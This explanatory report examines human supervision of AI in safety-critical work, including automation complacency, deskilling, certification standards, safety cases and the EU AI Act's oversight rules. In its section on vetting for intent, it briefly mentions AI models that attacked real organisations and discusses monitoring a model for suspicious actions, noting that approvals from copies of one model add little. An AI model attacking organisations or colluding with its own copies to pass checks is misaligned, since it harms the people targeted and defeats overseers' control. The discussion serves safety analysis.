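The problem persists with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not have been the cause.

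People and AI sometimes perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model did about 10% better than whichever of the two performed best alone. Ordering stock is not safety-critical, but the experiment shows that people can improve on the judgement of a modern AI.

### Watching for a failure that may never come

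A nurse or radiologist has to make a decision about every patient, but a supervisor who watches an AI do the work may go for years without needing to act. If the temperature in the reactor runs away once in ten years and the AI misses 1 runaway in 200, it will miss one every 2,000 years on average. A worker who is on duty for a quarter of the time over a 40-year career would face about one runaway and have a 1-in-200 chance of ever seeing the AI miss one.

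In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are badly suited to this job. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Parasuraman and Riley call it *abuse* when designers and managers automate work without considering how it will affect the people who remain.

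Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also compensate for a developing fault, so that nothing looks wrong until the fault is too large to control.

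Even an attentive supervisor may not be able to judge whether the automation is right. If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, asking a person to check every decision the computer makes gives them what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the operator was looking towards where she had put her phone. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her correctly or predicted her path. A driver who noticed her at that moment would have had time to stop.

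NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the operator had been in charge of the car for only about 19 minutes. Attention can therefore fail well before Bainbridge's half hour if there is something more interesting to look at. Investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency.

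### Do people lose the skills they no longer use?

Bainbridge also points out that experienced operators may lose their manual skills after years of monitoring automation. They still have to take over when something goes wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. The copilots of Air France Flight 447 were in a similar position when they suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do.

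Evidence from medicine is mixed. Sánchez describes a Polish study of doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a growth that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of colonoscopies in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. The 95% range for the change in the odds of finding one runs from an 18% fall to an 11% rise, while the Polish figures imply a 27% fall. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, but the Norwegian result makes it doubtful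 that a large loss of skill is inevitable.

These doctors also kept performing colonoscopies while they used the AI, which only pointed out growths they might have missed. A worker who watches an AI run a reactor gets no such practice. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, where that is impractical, practice regularly in a simulator. She concludes that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

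### Giving up on an AI after a mistake

People can also lose trust too easily. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants could earn money by betting on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

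Study participants lost confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. They tended to believe that people, unlike models, learn from their mistakes and can recognise unusual cases. People may also expect machines to be nearly perfect, so any error surprises them.

This reaction is partly reasonable. A worker who misreads an alarm may be more careful next time, but an AI that nobody has changed will probably misread the next alarm of the same type. But this is a reason to distrust the AI only on that type of alarm. An AI that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 cases, so most workers will soon see it fail. If they then ignore it and rely on their own judgement, and are right 90% of the time, they will make twice as many mistakes as the AI would.

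False alarms are another common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often forget how rare the dangerous event is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. If the reaction runs away once in ten years and the alarm sounds by mistake on 1 day in 100, there will be about 36 false alarms for every real one. Workers who have learned this may stop responding to the alarm. But with the costs assumed earlier, they should open the valve every time it sounds, because a 1-in-37 chance of a runaway is well above 1 in 1,000.

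### What people say and what they do

Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, but people who report less trust in an AI don't always rely on it less, according to *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies of risky decisions. Few of the studies measured how people's behaviour changed after the AI performed badly.

Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants detected 53.4% of the automation's failures if their questionnaire answers suggested they would be complacent about automation, and 18.7% otherwise. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

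Operators' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of how much they trust automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Counting how often they used the automation during the day would have suggested that they were happy to rely on it.

Even an accurate count of how often people accept advice leaves out whether they accept the right advice. Suppose two workers each receive 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each rejects 100:

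| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 86 | 14 | 28 |
| Worker 2 | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Always following the AI | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both workers accept 95% of the advice, which matches the AI's accuracy, but only Worker 1 is useful. A company therefore has to test its workers with some advice it knows is wrong, and count how often they reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

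### Which remedies work?

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing workers the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. It can help only if the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which isn't true of every model.

Explanations didn't make a significant difference in that analysis either. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found a possible reason. Participants typically saw about 30 cases in a single session, without practicing first or learning the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any group of participants feedback on whether they had been right.

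When participants received explanations but no such feedback, pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. With both, they did 0.30 better, although the 95% range runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. None of the studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

A shift worker gets almost no feedback on real emergencies, so the company would have to provide it in a simulator, including examples of the AI's failures. Some direct evidence supports this kind of training. In a 2008 experiment by Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but some complacency remained. Bainbridge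 warns against making automation fail deliberately during real operation, because operators would stop trusting it.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar ways of making people think first, using AI advice about nutrition. Participants accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw the AI's answer with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. A worker who has already written down "leave the valve shut" will know when the AI disagrees, whereas one who sees the advice first may never form their own opinion. But deciding first takes time, which may be short in an emergency, and people may stick to their first answer when the AI is right. It also doesn't help someone supervising an AI that acts by itself.

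When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, the company can avoid asking workers to choose between their own judgment and the AI's. It could open the valve whenever either the worker or the AI flags a runaway. If the worker misses 10% of runaways and the AI misses 5%, and their misses are independent, the valve will stay shut in only 0.5% of runaways. The company would spoil more batches, at $20,000 each, but one burst vessel costs as much as 1,000 spoiled batches.

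## How safety engineering decides what to entrust to people and to AI

Before the chemical company can let the worker or the AI open the valve, it has to show that whichever it chooses is fit for the job. Safety engineers approve people and equipment in different ways, and neither way fully suits an AI model.

### How a pilot and a program earn approval

In the United States, an airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience to qualify. Captains return to the simulator every six months, and those aged 40 or over also have a medical examination every six months. Airlines must give pilots at least 10 hours of rest before a period of duty, and a crew of two can fly for no more than 9 hours. A pilot who flies drunk can lose their licence and go to prison.

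Software on the same aircraft goes through a different process. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for flight software, engineers write down what the program must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace all the code back to requirements. The standard sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would be minor and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

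| | Airline pilot | Flight software |
|---|---|---|
| Before service | Training, written exams, flight tests, medical examination | Requirements, analysis, tests, review |
| Limits | Certain aircraft types, maximum working hours | One aircraft design and configuration |
| During service | Regular simulator and medical checks | Fault reports from airlines |
| After a change | Training for the new aircraft | Analysis of what the change affects, then new tests |
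| After a failure | Retraining, suspension or prosecution | Correction of every copy |

An examiner watches a pilot handle only a few emergencies. Nobody tests whether the pilot can recognise a runway with a shadow across it, because anyone with good eyesight can. A licence relies on many abilities that people share and examiners never check. Engineers can't assume that an AI has them, so passing the pilot's exam would be much weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a person.

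### Vetting for intent

Competence alone is not enough reason to entrust someone with a safety-critical task. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. He was a qualified pilot who had hidden a mental illness from his employer.

The nuclear industry screens people for intent as well as skill. The US Department of Energy runs a Human Reliability Program for people with access to nuclear weapons or the material used to make them. Every year, supervisors, medical staff and security officials review whether each person is still fit for the job. Participants also take random drug and alcohol tests. At commercial power stations, workers have to report colleagues whose behaviour worries them. Some tasks also require two people, so that neither can do serious harm alone.

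A company could apply some of these safeguards to AI by recording everything the model does and having a separate monitor look for suspicious actions. A background check is harder, because a new model has no record of conduct outside its developer's tests. Anthropic's tests did not predict the incidents in which its models attacked real organisations. Requiring two approvals also achieves little if both come from copies of the same model.

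### Why learned software doesn't fit the usual process

Nobody can fully specify what a runaway reaction looks like, so engineers have no complete set of requirements to trace a learned model back to. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepts that engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by breaking down the whole system's requirements, as they do for conventional software.

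The usual tests also reveal less about a neural network. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a conventional program opens the valve if the temperature is high and either the pressure is high or a second sensor agrees. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. A neural network doing the same job runs the readings through the same multiplications and additions on every alarm, so a single test can run all of its code and still show almost nothing about how it will respond to the next alarm. Its response depends on millions of learned numbers, and no engineer can say which requirement any one of them meets.

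### What regulators and standards bodies propose instead

EASA wants evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished program. Developers would state the conditions in which the AI will work, show that the data represent those conditions, test how the model performs on disturbed inputs, and monitor it in service. How much evidence they need would depend on the danger and on how much people rely on the AI. A tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently check its output.

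EASA also sorts AI by its relationship to the person using it. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI acts with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels roughly match the roles of adviser, supervised component and sole operator.

EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover AI that assists people or cooperates with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3, including operations where the person is at a distance or absent.

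In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in cars. Carmakers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI, specify what its training data must cover, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can later replace with a full standard or withdraw.

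Guidance for other industries is less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in draft. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

| Document | Covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
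| EASA's first proposal | Aviation AI that assists or cooperates with people | Not yet binding |
| EASA's draft guidance | Also AI that acts without a person | Comments closed on 12 August |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published, provisional |
| ISO/IEC technical report | AI and safety functions in general | Published, no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same subject | Draft |

BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that the 22440 guidance will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses AI. A company that chooses conventional protection needs to trust the AI much less.

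### Designing a plant that needs little trust in its AI

Suppose the AI controls the reactor's temperature from day to day, and a simple monitor triggers the automatic shutdown at a fixed temperature, whatever the AI does. Nobody can stop the reaction above 150°C. The temperature rises by at most 2°C a minute, the shutdown takes 6 minutes to work, and the sensor may read 3°C too low. The monitor therefore has to act at

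150 − (2 × 6) − 3 = 135°C

If the plant normally runs at 130°C, the AI can let the temperature rise 5 degrees before the monitor triggers a shutdown. The fallback has to be fast as well as simple, because if the shutdown took 10 minutes, the monitor would have to act at 127°C and the plant could never reach its normal temperature.

The AI still has to be fairly reliable. The shutdown fails 1 time in 100, and the company accepts one burst vessel in 10,000 years, so the shutdown can be needed at most once a century on average. If the AI's mistakes made the temperature run away once a year, the vessel would burst about once a century, which is 100 times too often.

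The company can reduce these demands by limiting the conditions in which the AI operates. A conventional controller could take over whenever the sensors disagree or the plant makes a new product. A simple program can check for both, but it is much harder to recognise an unfamiliar combination of readings that each look normal.

### Forecasting hydrogen leaks on a ship

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) proposes a design of this kind for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen has no colour or smell and can burn in air at concentrations between 4% and 75%. A conventional emergency shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps when sensors detect a concentration of 4%. This system has to meet its required safety integrity level without relying on the AI.

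The AI is meant to warn operators earlier, so that they can slow the refuelling or turn on ventilation before an expensive shutdown. It starts when a sensor reads more than 0.9%. During the next 10 seconds, seven small neural networks use readings from 29 sensors to estimate how fast hydrogen is escaping. A statistical model then forecasts how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty. One program rejects missing or frozen sensor readings, and another flags situations unlike the training data. The AI can recommend an action but can't carry it out.

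The researchers trained and tested the AI on 22 real releases and 10 simulated ones in a channel 5.8 metres long. On releases it had not seen, its forecasts were wrong by about 2.5 percentage points on average. That is a large error when the danger starts at 4%, although the error may be smaller near that limit, since many of the readings were much higher. The 95% ranges were cautious, containing 99% of the readings, but they were 12.8 points wide on average, so an operator could often see a range that included both harmless and flammable concentrations.

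These errors would not stop the shutdown from working, so Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at "usage level D" in the ISO/IEC report, the level for AI that has no effect on the safety function. However, the two systems aren't completely separate, because the AI receives copies of the shutdown's sensor readings. A faulty sensor could therefore give both wrong data.

The AI could also change what operators do. Suppose they now stop 50 of every 100 leaks before the hydrogen reaches 4%, but reassuring forecasts lead them to stop only 40. The shutdown would have to act 60 times instead of 50, and the risk of an explosion would rise by 20%. The design is acceptable only if the shutdown is reliable enough to handle every leak by itself. Nobody has yet tested the system with operators or on a ship.

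### What a safety case has to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The chemical company's main claim would be that its whole response to a runaway fails no more than 1 time in 1,000, which meets its target of one burst vessel in 10,000 years. The company could support that claim in several ways:

| Who responds | What the company has to show | Main evidence |
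|---|---|---|
| Worker, with the automatic shutdown as backup | A trained, rested worker fails about 1 time in 90 | Human reliability analysis, simulator sessions, training and shift records |
| AI, with the automatic shutdown as backup | This version fails no more than 1 time in 200 in the plant's operating conditions | Tests on new alarms, comparison of the tests with plant data, control of updates |
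| Worker and AI, either of whom can open the valve | The worker catches at least 80% of the runaways that the AI misses | Tests of workers on the AI's own misses |

For the designs with a shutdown, the company also has to show that no single event, such as the failure of a shared sensor or power supply, is likely to disable both the shutdown and the operator's response. Both designs would then easily meet the target.

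Relying on the worker and the AI without a shutdown is harder to justify. If they fail independently, the vessel will burst about once in 180,000 years. If the worker misses half of the runaways that the AI misses, the vessel will burst once in 4,000 years, which is too often. The pair just meets the target at the 80% shown in the table.

The company could collect runaways that the AI missed in simulation and test whether workers catch them. If workers caught all 14 of 14 such cases, and the cases were typical and different enough from one another, the company could be 95% confident that workers catch at least 80% of the runaways the AI misses. If the AI misses 1 runaway in 200, the company would need to simulate about 2,800 runaways to collect 14 cases.

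Some engineers now use AI to write parts of the hazard analysis behind a safety case. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards spend most of their time checking it and too little looking for what it left out. Suppose an engineer finds 70% of hazards and an AI finds 60%. Working separately, the two would find 88% between them if their omissions were independent. If reading the AI's list first cut the engineer's chance of finding each remaining hazard to 25%, the two would find only 70%, the same as the engineer alone. The argument is based on a theoretical model, not measurements, but engineers can easily avoid the problem by writing their own list first.

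### Human oversight as a legal requirement

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many safety components. Article 14 requires developers to design each such system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The European Union explains that standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the use, and some industries will get equivalent rules through their own laws, as *What the Omnibus changed outside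 the AI Act* describes:

| Use of AI | Oversight rules |
|---|---|
| Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water | Article 14 from 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Article 14 from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Equivalent rules in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft | Future aviation rules must take Article 14 into account |

Companies can keep selling a system they put on the market before the deadline, as long as they don't significantly change its design. This gives them a reason to delay major updates, including some that would make the system safer.

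Critics doubt that the people in these roles can do what the law expects. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that such laws require a person to be present but don't ensure that the person can supervise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that people who trust automation more detect fewer of its failures, so a more accurate AI is harder to supervise. The essay says Article 14 doesn't acknowledge this problem. The article does mention automation bias, but requires only that supervisors can "remain aware" of it, and knowing about a bias doesn't remove it.

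The effect of human oversight requirements will depend largely on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. At the chemical plant, a checklist would confirm that there is a stop button and that the worker has taken a course, while an experiment would measure how often the worker rejects wrong advice.

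### Authority and blame

A human supervisor who catches few of the AI's errors can still be useful. Someone needs the authority to stop the plant and has to answer for the decision afterwards. The supervisor may also know things the AI doesn't, such as that a maintenance crew is standing next to the vessel. And a supervisor who could be injured or prosecuted has reasons to be careful that an AI lacks.

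But the supervisor may have responsibility without much control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, this person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Htin applies the idea to the Uber crash in Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had some control, but Uber had given her a job that depended on staying alert while the car drove itself.

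American courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Htin points out that if a hospital installs an AI to detect tumours that people can't see, no amount of effort would let a doctor check its findings, so *B* is effectively infinite for the doctor. Developers and hospitals have cheaper precautions, such as showing when a case is unlike the training data and training staff on the AI's failures. Htin wants courts to presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard.

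The chemical company can also give its workers real authority. It is fairer to hold a worker responsible for leaving the valve shut if they can stop the reactor without permission and their manager doesn't complain about each spoiled batch.

### Keeping the second pilot and removing the train driver

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. EASA studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could show that it was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot would need time to wake up and understand the situation.

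The "1% rule" used by aviation doctors shows how much the second pilot contributes. It allows a pilot to keep flying if their chance of sudden incapacitation is at most 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that a tenth of flying time is critical, and that incapacitation during that time leads to an accident 1 time in 100 because the other pilot usually takes over. The chance of a fatal accident from incapacitation is then about one in a billion per hour. To match that figure with one pilot at the controls, the automation and the resting pilot would have to cope with all but 1 in 1,000 incapacitations.

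Trains on Line 14 of the Paris Metro have run without drivers since the line opened in 1998. The tunnel keeps out other traffic, doors along the platforms keep people off the track, and a train can usually stop safely. Engineers could therefore specify what a train must never do, such as enter a section of track that another train occupies. The safety software is conventional and does not use machine learning, and the engineers proved mathematically that it meets its specification.

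Waymo runs cars without drivers on city streets, although nobody can write a complete specification for driving there. It relies instead on its crash record, limits on where its cars drive, help from remote staff, and the cars' ability to stop, though stopping is not always safe when an ambulance is behind them.
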